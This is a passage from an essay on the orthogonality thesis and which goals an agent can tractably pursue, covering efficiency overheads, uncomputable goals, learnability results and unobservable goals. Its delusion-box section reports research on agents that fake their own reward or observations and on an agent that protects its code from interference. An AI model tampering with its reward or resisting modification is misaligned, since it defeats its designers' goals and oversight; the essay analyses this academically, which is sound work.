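The draft ends with what he calls a Bayesian version of the thesis. For all anyone knows at present, people could build superintelligences with more or less any goal. That range will narrow as people learn which methods work and what the designers want, although the range that physics allows will stay the same. He expects the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" in practice by the eve of the first AIs, because people will be able to predict their likely goals.

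### How efficient must the agent be?

The weak thesis itself doesn't require agents to be efficient, but a physical agent that wastes enough computing power won't have the resources to pursue its goal at all. Christiano (2015) similarly argues that if "can exist" means physically possible, the thesis has to be about efficient agents, because physical systems have limited resources.

Yudkowsky's standard is 95% efficiency, while Christiano's is efficiency approaching 100%. Their disagreement matters most when the overhead of pursuing a goal is a constant share of an agent's resources. If pursuing paperclips uses up 3% of an agent's computing power, however large the agent is, the agent meets Yudkowsky's standard but never Christiano's. A fixed overhead, such as a gigabyte of memory for a description of the goal, would cripple a small agent but become negligible for a large one, so it is compatible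 with efficiency approaching 100%.

Christiano thinks inefficiencies of the first kind are plausible. In a reply on Arbital, he imagines powerful agents with many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves but bad at serving the agent's overall goal. Keeping these in check might take constant effort, and an agent with simple values might need less of it. He also suspects that taking methods that optimise sensory signals and redirecting them towards any other goal might use up a constant share of resources.

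He doesn't claim that any of this is true, only that 99% confidence in orthogonality is unjustified as long as nobody can rule it out. If the standard were 50% efficiency, he would still reject 99% confidence, but he would at least call orthogonality "very likely". The only robust argument he sees for orthogonality is that *unbounded* agents can probably have any goal, and he calls even that "a bit dicey". An agent with unlimited computation can also waste almost all of it and still succeed, so its success doesn't show how much efficiency a limited agent would lose.

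Arbital replies that there is "no known reason to expect" limited maximisers of worthwhile happiness to be possible but limited paperclip maximisers to be impossible. This is fair, but the lack of a known reason is weak support for 99% confidence, particularly when hardly anyone has looked for one.

Christiano uses a toy race between two projects to estimate how much a small inefficiency would matter. The more productive project takes over the world. Luck typically raises or lowers each project's productivity by a factor of two, with the logarithm of productivity normally distributed with standard deviation ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Project A is 95% as efficient as project B.

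A wins if ln A − ln B is above zero. The average of this difference is ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051. If the two projects' luck is independent, its standard deviation is √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980. So

P(A wins) = Φ(−0.051 / 0.980) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.479,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is Christiano's figure of about 48%. The handicap costs A only two percentage points because luck matters far more than a 5% difference in efficiency.

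Christiano adds that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. Suppose the race has 100 rounds with fresh luck in each, and the product of the results decides the winner. The average difference in the logarithms is then 100 times as large, but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large, so A's chance of winning falls to Φ(−0.52), or about 30%. After 1,000 rounds it is about 5%. The handicap from 95% efficiency is therefore small only in a short race.

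After allowing for other factors, such as how likely the good side was to lose anyway, Christiano guesses that the actual loss would be tenths of a percent, which he calls "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He is more worried about people who sloppily conclude that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is 0.0001% as effective. In the one-round race, a project with 10% efficiency wins about one time in a hundred, while one with 0.0001% efficiency essentially never wins. He therefore prefers to aim for efficiency approaching 100%, unless that turns out to be impossible.

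Yudkowsky's companion entry on Arbital also considers an agent that wants to promote flourishing lives and has a 5% overhead from, for example, checking that none of its own computations is sentient. He replies that a competent agent can simply accept this overhead. It could build more efficient subagents to hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back. This is convincing about what the agent would build, but it doesn't address competition from a rival without the overhead. Such a rival matters for predicting which agents will end up in charge, but not for the weak thesis. Even 10% efficiency would satisfy that thesis if the remaining resources were enough to make paperclips.

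### The cost of representing a goal

Representing a goal uses some of an agent's capacity. A critic of the strong thesis argues that very complex goals may need fairly intelligent agents to represent them well. Animals that can't do mathematics, for instance, won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do.

A 2026 forum post gives a starker example, a worm with 302 neurons. The worm seems to have goals, such as avoiding very hot or cold places, but it has no concept of a job and so can't want one. The post concludes that this refutes the orthogonality thesis.

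It does refute the version of the thesis that says any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. But Bostrom had already made an exception for very unintelligent systems with complex motives, and the weak thesis only requires that *some* possible agent can want to do a given task, which is obviously true.

One commenter on the post replied that conceptual complexity should count as part of computational tractability. An agent can't estimate how well a policy scores on U without some representation of U, so the first of Yudkowsky's two questions already involves representation. This isn't obvious, since he uses "tractability" only for the search for external actions. The payment test gives the same result, because no offer of money could get the worm to look for a job.

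The post's author also argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. An agent is always smaller than its world, so its internal model has to compress that world, and some concepts will be too large to fit. But an agent can refer to things that it can't store. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope, a description that stays short however long the text is. Likewise, the goal of making the universe's hash zero fits in one sentence, even though the file it refers to wouldn't fit in any computer. Indirect reference solves the storage problem, but evaluating the goal still requires finding out what the reference points to.

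Christiano notes that agents with complex goals are still at a slight disadvantage if a reference to a goal takes up more room than the simplest goals do. He imagines a system that devotes one part in a billion of its storage to its goal. If that information is spread evenly, a component with a hundred million bits contains a tenth of a bit about the goal, which is effectively nothing. Components of that size have to do generic work, such as laying rails, and only much larger parts of the system can take account of what the rails are for.

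In Yudkowsky's chain of subgoals, nearly all the thinking goes into the lower levels, and the chain depends on that work being generic, or the same whatever the final goal is. Christiano worries that generic work may not be possible at some level of organisation, because competent behaviour there has to have the goal built in. More complex goals would then need at least slightly more work. He doesn't say how much more, and his broader point is that "we really don't know what's going on here".

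An agent might also save memory by simplifying its goal. Bostrom observes that if part of a utility function takes a lot of memory to store and is very unlikely to matter, the agent has a reason to delete it. A paperclip maker might drop a long clause about how to count clips that fall into black holes. Its new goal would be slightly wrong by its original standard, but it would probably make more paperclips with the memory it saved.

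### Having a goal and making progress on it

A reader objected to the critic who holds that complex goals need intelligent agents, saying that people often want things beyond their abilities. The critic partly agreed, replying that "computationally tractable" was Yudkowsky's framing and might be too narrow, and that the intended point was more like the example of animals that can't do mathematics. The reader answered that this example was about understanding a goal, not about working out which actions would achieve it.

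A similar dispute arose under Yudkowsky's own Arbital entry. Geraschenko (2016) worried that people defend a true but useless form of orthogonality and then apply a useful but implausible one. A later objection in the same thread was that the argument from tractable search seems to be about how hard different goals are to *accomplish*, not how hard they are to *hold*.

The orthogonality thesis can mean that for any goal an agent could represent, some possible agent has it. It can also mean that for any tractable goal, some possible agent has it and makes progress on it, where progress only means doing better than by ignoring the goal. Armstrong explicitly allows impossible goals, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't exclude them, so both defend something close to the first claim. Yudkowsky commits himself to the second by using the word "optimises".

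Whether the first claim holds for hopeless goals depends on what it takes to have a goal. For example, an alchemist might spend his life trying to turn lead into gold in a furnace and fail because no furnace can do it.

Armstrong's rough test for a goal is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from different starts. The alchemist ends up with a lot of hot lead wherever he starts, so the test, taken literally, implies that he wants hot lead. This is a problem for Armstrong because he calls disproving modus ponens "a perfectly fine goal" for an intelligence to have. He also judges intelligence by whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, and an agent whose only goal is impossible can't do that.

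One could repair the test by asking what the agent would achieve if the goal were possible, or by looking at the intermediate steps. The alchemist reliably gets lead, fuel and old manuscripts in whatever town he is in, and these make sense only as means to gold.

Bostrom instead looks inside the agent for a connection between its motives and its decisions. The alchemist meets this test because his wish for gold determines how he spends his days. A sentence about gold that he remembered but that never affected his decisions would not be one of his goals. On this account, an agent can have a goal that it fails to achieve all its life, as long as it has enough processing power for the goal to guide its choices.

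The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a third account, the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts the thing's behaviour, the thing really does have those beliefs and desires. The method works well for the alchemist, since anyone who knows that he wants gold, and that he wrongly believes a hotter furnace will help, can predict that he will buy more charcoal. His failure to make gold doesn't count against the account, because his false beliefs are part of the explanation.

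The 2026 post distinguishes between the goals an observer can infer from what something reliably brings about and the goals an agent represents to itself. In the first sense, the worm has the goal of spreading its genes, though it knows nothing about genes. Outcome-based accounts, including Armstrong's and the post's first sense, allow very simple systems to have complicated goals but have trouble with agents that always fail. An account based on the agent's own representations handles the alchemist easily but has difficulty with the worm.

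The hash of the universe is a harder case for all three accounts than the alchemist. Suppose an agent wants the hash to be zero and knows that no action makes this any more likely. It won't reliably reach any particular outcome, so by Armstrong's test it doesn't have the goal. On Bostrom's account it could still have the goal if its decision-making is set up to act on any method it found, even though it never finds one. On Dennett's account an observer has no reason to attribute the goal, because the agent would behave the same way if it didn't care about the hash. If the agent were less certain, it might keep looking for a method, and an observer could then predict that search by attributing the goal.

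## Goals whose satisfaction cannot be computed or is undefined

An agent that wants the hash of the universe to be zero has a hopeless but clear goal, because every outcome either has that hash or doesn't. Other goals may have no defined score for outcomes, or may have one that cannot be computed.

### Contradictory and circular goals

Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time, which is logically impossible. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, every possible outcome scores 0, so the score is easy to calculate but gives the agent nothing to optimise. In the example of the universe's hash, all policies look equally good only because the agent knows so little, but no amount of knowledge would help with the apples. A person offered money by aliens to achieve this goal could cut an apple in half and argue about what counts as an apple,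 but that would be a different goal, and the aliens could refuse to pay.

When preferences are circular, no option is best or even tied for best. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. A utility function for this agent would need U(apple) > U(pear) > U(plum) > U(apple), so the apple would have to score higher than itself. The agent can still choose between any two fruits, but if all three are available, it will prefer another fruit to whichever one it picks. If it holds a plum and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers, a trader can give it a pear, then an apple, then the same plum again, leaving it three cents poorer.

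The payment test fails for circular preferences. The aliens would have to pay more for an apple than for a pear, more for a pear than for a plum, and more for a plum than for an apple, which is impossible.

Geraschenko used circular preferences as another case in which the argument from the huge number of possible minds proves too much. Yudkowsky replied that better arguments for orthogonality, such as the argument that agents will protect their goals, don't extend to circular preferences. In his example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because the results would be bad by his present values. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why this argument fails for circular preferences, but presumably an agent that can always find something it likes better has no fixed standard for refusing the pill.

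A few lines of code could create an agent with circular preferences over fruit, but the agent wouldn't optimise anything. The weak thesis is about utility functions, so it excludes such preferences without a special rule. This doesn't resolve Geraschenko's wider worry about restricting the space of goals.

### Goals that no finite history settles

The goal "press the button eventually" contains no contradiction and is easy to achieve, but failure is hard to check. Once the agent has pressed the button, it has succeeded for good. If it hasn't pressed the button after a million days, it still hasn't failed, because it might press it the next day.

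Computer scientists write goals like this in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control tasks. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", getting a car up a hill is "eventually at the goal", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is "eventually always up".

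A finite history can show that an "always" goal has failed, but never that it has been met. For an "eventually" goal, the reverse is true. A finite history can't settle an "eventually always" goal either way, since a pendulum that has stayed up for a year may still fall, and one that has fallen may rise again and stay up. A formula is *finitary* if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true, as with "up for the next 100 steps".

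A goal with no deadline can also leave an agent without an optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it on day t earns t paperclips. Each day earns more than the one before, so no day is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. Every outcome still has a score, and the agent can do very well by settling for day one million.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, from rewards to other utility functions, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*. Here, continuous means that for any margin, there is a number of steps after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. Neither "press the button eventually" nor the growing reward meets this condition.

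### The procrastination paradox

In the best-known version of the procrastination paradox, nobody gains anything by waiting. A series of agents, one for each day, want someone to press a button eventually. Each can press it or leave it to the next day's agent, and each acts only on a proof that its choice will lead to someone pressing it. Monday's agent knows that Tuesday's will also act only on such a proof. Because it trusts Tuesday's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button even if it does nothing, so it does nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button even though every agent has a proof that someone will.

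Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains what goes wrong. If every theory in an infinite series contains the usual axioms for whole numbers and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then the theories can have only nonstandard models. These are number systems that include extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a system, "Someone presses the button on day n" can hold for an n that no actual count of days reaches.

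The paradox needs both the chain of trust and the lack of a deadline. If the goal were to press the button by Friday, the agent acting on Friday could not leave it to a successor. The goal itself remains easy, since any of the agents could achieve it by pressing the button, but a particular way of reasoning about it fails.

### Which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn by trial how to achieve its goal. Yang and colleagues ask when it can do this with a guarantee. A goal is *PAC-learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can, in any environment, find a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

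"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is satisfied. "Stay up for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because it sets no limit on how long reaching the goal may take.

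The proof uses two environments, building 1 and building 2, that an agent may be unable to tell apart. Each has a room with two levers. In building 1, each pull of the left lever drops the agent into a treasury with probability p, and each pull of the right lever drops it into a dungeon with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In building 2, the levers are swapped. The agent's goal is to reach the treasury eventually. It cannot leave the treasury or the dungeon, although it may start again during training. If it keeps pulling the correct lever forever, it reaches the treasury with probability 1, and if it keeps pulling the wrong one, it is certain to fail.

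Until the agent has fallen through a trapdoor, it has no evidence about which building it is in. Any rule it uses to pick a final policy in that situation will do badly at least half the time in one of the buildings. The chance that N pulls produce no fall is at least (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a bad policy is at least half of that. Keeping this chance down to δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

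To keep the risk of failure to 10%, the agent needs at least 1,609 pulls if p = 1/1,000 and about 1.6 million if p = 1/1,000,000. Since p could be smaller still, no number of pulls chosen in advance is enough for every environment.

The same argument covers every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, some sequence of events can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. Yang and colleagues have the agent go through this sequence while it waits for a trapdoor, so learning to satisfy the formula amounts to learning to reach the treasury. They also tested existing learning algorithms on the two-lever problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

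The theorem rules out a general guarantee of success, but an agent can still succeed. In either building, an agent that keeps training will eventually fall through a trapdoor and learn which lever to pull. If it knows a lower bound on p, it can also work out in advance how long to train. Like the earlier result on undecidable planning, the theorem concerns all environments, including ones designed to be difficult. In an ordinary room with a button, "press the button eventually" is tractable by any sensible standard, even though the goal isn't PAC-learnable.

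### Discounting and finite evaluation

In a later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Yang, Littman and Carbin give a sufficient condition for goals with numerical scores to be learnable. If the score is continuous, some algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy from a limited number of trials. If the score is also computable, the algorithm needs only a limited amount of computation. This time they don't require either limit to be polynomial, so a learnable goal may still be very slow to learn.

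The method ignores the distant future. It picks a number of steps H after which nothing can change the score by more than a small margin, fills in the rest of the history arbitrarily, and gives the agent the resulting score as a single reward at step H. Algorithms with guarantees already exist for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. The method works for any computable score because a program that computes the score to a given accuracy must halt, and it can read only finitely many steps before it does.

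Discounted rewards are the standard example. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts for 0.99 times as much as it would have one step earlier. The total can be at most 100. With a discount factor γ, everything after the first H steps adds at most

γ^H / (1 − γ),

which for γ = 0.99 is 100 × 0.99^H. This falls below 0.1 when H reaches 688. Someone who has watched the first 688 steps therefore knows the total to within 0.1, even if the agent goes on forever. With γ = 0.9999 it takes about 115,000 steps.

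"Eventually" can get similar treatment. In one variant of temporal logic, each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. If the chance to press the button expires with probability 1% a day, the probability that it is still open after 230 days is less than 10%, so by then the probability of success is settled to within 0.1.

These repairs change the goal. A paperclip maker that discounts by 1% a year values a paperclip 688 years from now about a thousandth as much as one today, and may use up resources that an undiscounted maximiser would save. The discounted goal is easier to evaluate, but this doesn't show that the original goal was tractable.

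The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Yang and colleagues describe a goal that every history satisfies except one, the sequence *abaabaaab…*, in which the runs of *a* keep getting longer. The score isn't continuous, because a history can match the forbidden sequence for a million steps and then diverge. But an agent with finite memory in a finite environment has no chance of matching it forever, so it succeeds whatever it does. Yang and colleagues know of no goal in the literature with this structure.

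### When the expected score doesn't exist

Even if every outcome has a score, an uncertain agent needs the probability-weighted average of those scores, and this average may not exist. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and makes 2^n paperclips if that happens on toss n. The probability of this is 1/2^n, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, and the sum is infinite. If the person instead destroys 2^n paperclips whenever n is even, the sum becomes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which has no value because the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

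*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) shows that an agent faces such games all the time if it gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its evidence, as AIXI does. Longer programs may get less probability, provided the probabilities have a computable lower bound. De Blanc proves that a computable utility function has a convergent expected value for this agent if and only if the function is bounded.

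The proof starts from the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list can output. As n grows, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new maximum, there is a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed so far but on which the environment will now deliver at least that much utility, positive or negative. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many of them add a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility sum, which therefore can't converge.

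de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on what they perceive. If such a utility function is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of *every* policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower bound either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no way to choose between policies by expected utility.

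De Blanc suggests avoiding the problem with a bounded utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or one that doesn't depend only on perceptions. He questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families. Under this assumption, the theorem doesn't directly cover an agent that wants actual paperclips, although he thinks it may be possible to generalise the argument.

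If the problem does generalise, the payment test has a weakness. The number of paperclips has no upper bound, so for an agent that values each one equally, the expected score could be a divergent sum. A person who makes paperclips for money probably won't have this problem, because nobody's life gets a trillion times better with a trillion times as much money. That gives the person a reason to ignore a wild story about 10^(10^100) paperclips, and the agent doesn't have the same reason. The paid version of the task could then be tractable even though the agent's own version had no defined expected score.

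The weak thesis needs only one suitable agent, and an agent with a bounded utility function would be enough. The score for n paperclips could be n/(n + 10^30), which is always below 1. This function ranks guaranteed outcomes as before, since more paperclips always score higher, but it changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with 10^30 paperclips has a score of 0.5. It would refuse to swap them for an even chance of 3 × 10^30 or nothing, which has an expected score of 0.375, although the gamble raises the expected number of paperclips by half. Whether this agent has the same goal depends on whether "make paperclips" includes an attitude to risk, which the phrase leaves unclear.

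### Histories that stop

A utility function defined on infinite histories may be undefined on finite ones. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, and no algorithm can remove them all. One can treat such a stop as the agent's death, but the utility function must then assign a value to dying at that point.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t, and a dead agent receives zero reward from then on. Always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1.

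Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers to risk death. In a world that never ended, the same subtraction would lower both totals by 3 and leave the agent's choice unchanged. Here it affects the choice because death is still worth zero, which makes that zero a substantive part of the goal.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a hypothesis ceasing to make predictions usually indicates the agent's death. They suggest treating the future it leaves unpredicted as unknown, so that the agent works with a set of possible probability distributions. The agent then doesn't have to assign a value to death, but it needs a rule for choosing actions without knowing which distribution is correct.

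### Infinite worlds

In an infinite universe, the total number of paperclips can be undefined, even for an agent that knows exactly what will happen. If there are already infinitely many paperclips, the total stays infinite whether the agent makes one more or melts down a million, so it is the same under every policy.

When there are infinitely many good and bad outcomes, their values may have no total. For example, there could be infinitely many planets that score +1 and infinitely many that score −1. Adding them alternately, starting with +1, gives a running total that switches between 1 and 0 forever. Adding two good planets for every bad one gives a total that grows without limit, even though every planet is still counted. Events in time have a natural order, but planets in space have none that would determine which sum is correct.

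An agent may not need a total score for each policy to rank them. If two policies lead to the same infinite universe except that one yields an extra paperclip, the agent can rank them by that difference of 1, although neither has a finite score. This works whenever the agent's choices affect only finitely many things. That is a reasonable assumption in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, because the agent can reach only a finite region.

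The method can fail if the agent could affect infinitely many places, because the sum of the differences may diverge too. Uncertainty is another problem, because the agent may have to average over differences with no upper limit. But for a paperclip maker in one corner of an infinite universe, comparing differences seems good enough. A goal can therefore be tractable even if its total score is undefined, as long as the agent can compare the options it has.

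### Preferences without a function of worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, reaches a similar idea from the theory of rational choice. He argues against "reductive utility", the view that worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe and that an agent's preferences come from a computable function that gives each world a number.

Demski's counterexample to reductive utility is a button worth 10 if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. Each possible history can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and a 0 on every other day. A program can search the string and print 10 when it finds a 1, but if every digit is 0, it searches forever and never prints −10. The preference is easy to understand, but no computable function of complete histories represents it. A defender of reductive utility might welcome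 excluding such a paradoxical preference, but Demski thinks that anyone who considers it legitimate has a reason to give up the reductive view.

He prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "I push the button today". There need be no complete worlds underneath. The utilities only have to fit together, so that if A and B can't both happen,

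U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the agent initially thinks it has a 1/2 chance of never pushing the button, a 1/4 chance of pushing it on day 1, a 1/8 chance on day 2, and so on. The expected utility is zero. After one day without a push, the chance that it will ever push the button is 1/3 and the expected utility is about −3.3. After ten days, the chance is 1/1,025 and the expected utility is about −9.98. The agent can calculate these values without examining an infinite history. It also knows that pushing the button now is worth 10, so it pushes.

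A review published under the post objects that the calculation is easy only because the example has convenient probabilities. The reviewer imagines a randomly chosen computer program, with a push on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process, but the probability of a push is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program ever halts, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Running more and more programs and counting those that have halted gives an improving lower bound, but there is no general way to tell how far that bound is below the true value. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

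The objection shows that switching from worlds to events doesn't make expected utilities computable in general, but it is weaker evidence that the goal is intractable. If the agent can push the button itself, it should do so whatever the value of Chaitin's constant. The constant affects only some choices, such as whether to accept a bet that the program will halt.

Demski admits that harder cases remain. He would like to base the agent's expectations on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. If waiting had a real benefit, such an agent could put off the push forever while coherently believing that it would push some day, and no finite amount of evidence could conclusively show its mistake.

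Whether Demski's kind of agent meets the tractability condition therefore depends on the decisions it faces. It clearly does with a plain button. Yudkowsky states the condition in terms of U-scores for outcomes, which these agents may not have, but we can restate it for them as whether a paid person could work out which available actions lead to the events the agent prefers.

### Which of these goals meet the condition

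The goals differ in whether an outcome has a score at all, and in how much of the score an agent can work out.

| Goal | Does each outcome have a score? | What can the agent calculate? |
|---|---|---|
| Apples over pears, pears over plums, plums over apples | No | Which of two fruits it prefers |
| The balance of good and bad planets in an infinite universe | Only once someone fixes an order for adding them up | Differences within its reach |
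| The button pushed at some time | Yes, but no program can compute it for every history | A success once it happens, but never a final failure |
| Rewards discounted at 0.99 | Yes | The total to within 0.1 after 688 steps |

If a goal has no defined score, the weak thesis as written doesn't apply to it. Someone would first have to replace the goal with one that ranks outcomes, as comparing differences does for the planets. For circular preferences, this would require giving up one of them.

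A goal can be tractable even if its score is defined but uncomputable, because the agent only has to tell better actions from worse ones. The goal is not tractable if the choice between those actions depends on the part of the score that no one can compute.

An agent that can approximate the score and knows enough about the environment can answer Yudkowsky's first question, how well a given policy would do. It may still be unable to answer the second, how to find a policy that does well. For example, an agent can check whether a file has an all-zero hash but may be unable to find such a file.

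## Goals whose satisfaction cannot be observed

An agent can achieve some goals without ever finding out that it has, whereas an agent that finds a file with an all-zero hash can check that it has succeeded.

Suppose a paperclip maker sends a probe carrying a small automatic factory toward a distant galaxy. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, after some billions of years the probe will cross the cosmic event horizon, beyond which no signal from it can get back. If the factory only starts work after that, the sender will never learn whether it made a single paperclip. But the sender can still do a lot to make success likely by testing the factory at home, tracking the probe for the first part of the journey, and relying on the laws of physics being the same on both sides of the horizon.

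Observing an outcome, predicting it and influencing it are different abilities. Astronomers can predict and observe an eclipse, but they can't influence it. Someone who waves an arm today probably influences the weather a few months from now and will be able to observe that weather, but can't predict whether the wave will make it wetter or drier. Someone who launches a probe they will never hear from again can predict and influence the result without observing it. To make progress on a goal, an agent needs to predict and influence the outcome. Observation matters mostly because it improves predictions, and the agent can often get the observations it needs from similar cases nearby.

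An agent runs into difficulty when nothing it can observe bears on its goal, even indirectly. Suppose a button outside a sealed vault either creates a thousand paperclips inside or destroys a thousand, and the agent can never get evidence about which. If it thinks the two are equally likely, pressing the button has an expected value of zero, and the agent is as helpless as it was with the hash of the universe. If it has a hunch that creation is 60% likely, the expected gain is 200 paperclips and it should press, though it could never find out if the hunch was wrong.

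The payment test can hide this problem. If the aliens can see into the vault and pay for each paperclip, the person can press the button once, check their bank balance, and learn what the button does. An agent that wants the paperclips for their own sake doesn't get this information. For a fair comparison, the aliens would have to pay in one lump sum after all the work is over. The probe still passes the test under those terms, but the vault fails.

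### Sense-data goals and world goals

The money also changes what the person wants. If the aliens were easy to fool, someone who only cared about getting paid might as well show them a photograph of paperclips. A *sense-data goal* is about the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal or a camera image. A *world goal* is about the state of the world, whatever the inputs show. The two goals often lead to the same actions, but they lead to different ones as soon as the agent can tamper with its inputs.

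Some designs can only have goals about what they observe. AIXI treats each hypothesis about its environment as a program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, and it uses only the program's output. One program might simulate a whole warehouse of paperclips and another just the image on the camera, but if their outputs match, AIXI has no reason to prefer the first world to the second. AIXI-tl, which limits the length and running time of the programs, has the same restriction. Yudkowsky says in Arbital that it would not be easy to rework the architecture to give it the goal of creating massive diamonds in its environment.

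The weak thesis requires only that one suitable design exist, so AIXI-tl doesn't refute it. That still leaves open what a design with a goal about the world would look like.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out what several agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could tamper with their inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

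Their reinforcement-learning agent wants a high reward signal, with a maximum of 1 per step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P, since the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth less than

P·r̄ + (1 − P),

because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent therefore starts using the box at the latest when P > 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, this happens when P passes two thirds. If it brings 0.9, P has to reach about 0.91. Exploring can make the agent almost certain that the box exists, so a good honest income only delays the switch.

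A goal-seeking agent also uses the box to fake its observations if its goal depends only on what it observes. In Ring and Orseau's version, success loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but a fake sequence of three observations would also satisfy it. The agent will try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1-in-128 chance that the box exists. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

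The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It can't learn anything about the rest of the world from a signal it wrote itself, so it has a reason to leave the delusion box alone. So a goal about inputs doesn't have to lead to self-deception, although this is a very particular goal. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are full proofs. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

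"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for what the reinforcement-learning agent does, because the agent isn't mistaken about anything. Its goal was to get a high reward number, which it did, and it can still receive accurate information about the world alongside the fake reward. That goal was tractable, far more so than whatever its designers had in mind.

An agent that controls its own reward may still act on the world. Ring and Orseau also consider the case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. Once it controls its reward, the only remaining threat is interference.

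### Scoring the model instead of the input

Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give an agent a world goal even though inputs are all it ever receives. Under the scheme that Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes, the agent first uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment. It then scores what the model implies about the world. If h is the history, q₀ the model and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the score is

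u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z),

where the sum runs over every z. In words, the agent averages over the ways the world might be, given everything it has seen and done.

It is important that the agent's model include what the agent has done. Suppose an agent wants a warehouse full of paperclips and watches the warehouse through a camera. Honest work fills the warehouse with probability 0.9, while hanging a photograph in front of the lens always makes it look full. An agent that scores the camera image gets 0.9 for work and 1 for the photograph, so it hangs up the photograph. An agent that scores the warehouse's state using its model takes into account that it hung up the photograph. It might conclude that the warehouse has a 2% chance of being full, so the photograph scores 0.02, compared with 0.9 for work.

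Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he thinks they are in the kitchen, and resting, since he can't hear them. He cares whether they are happy and judges this from his mental model of the house, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong. He is willing to watch a film because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't update his beliefs about the dogs.

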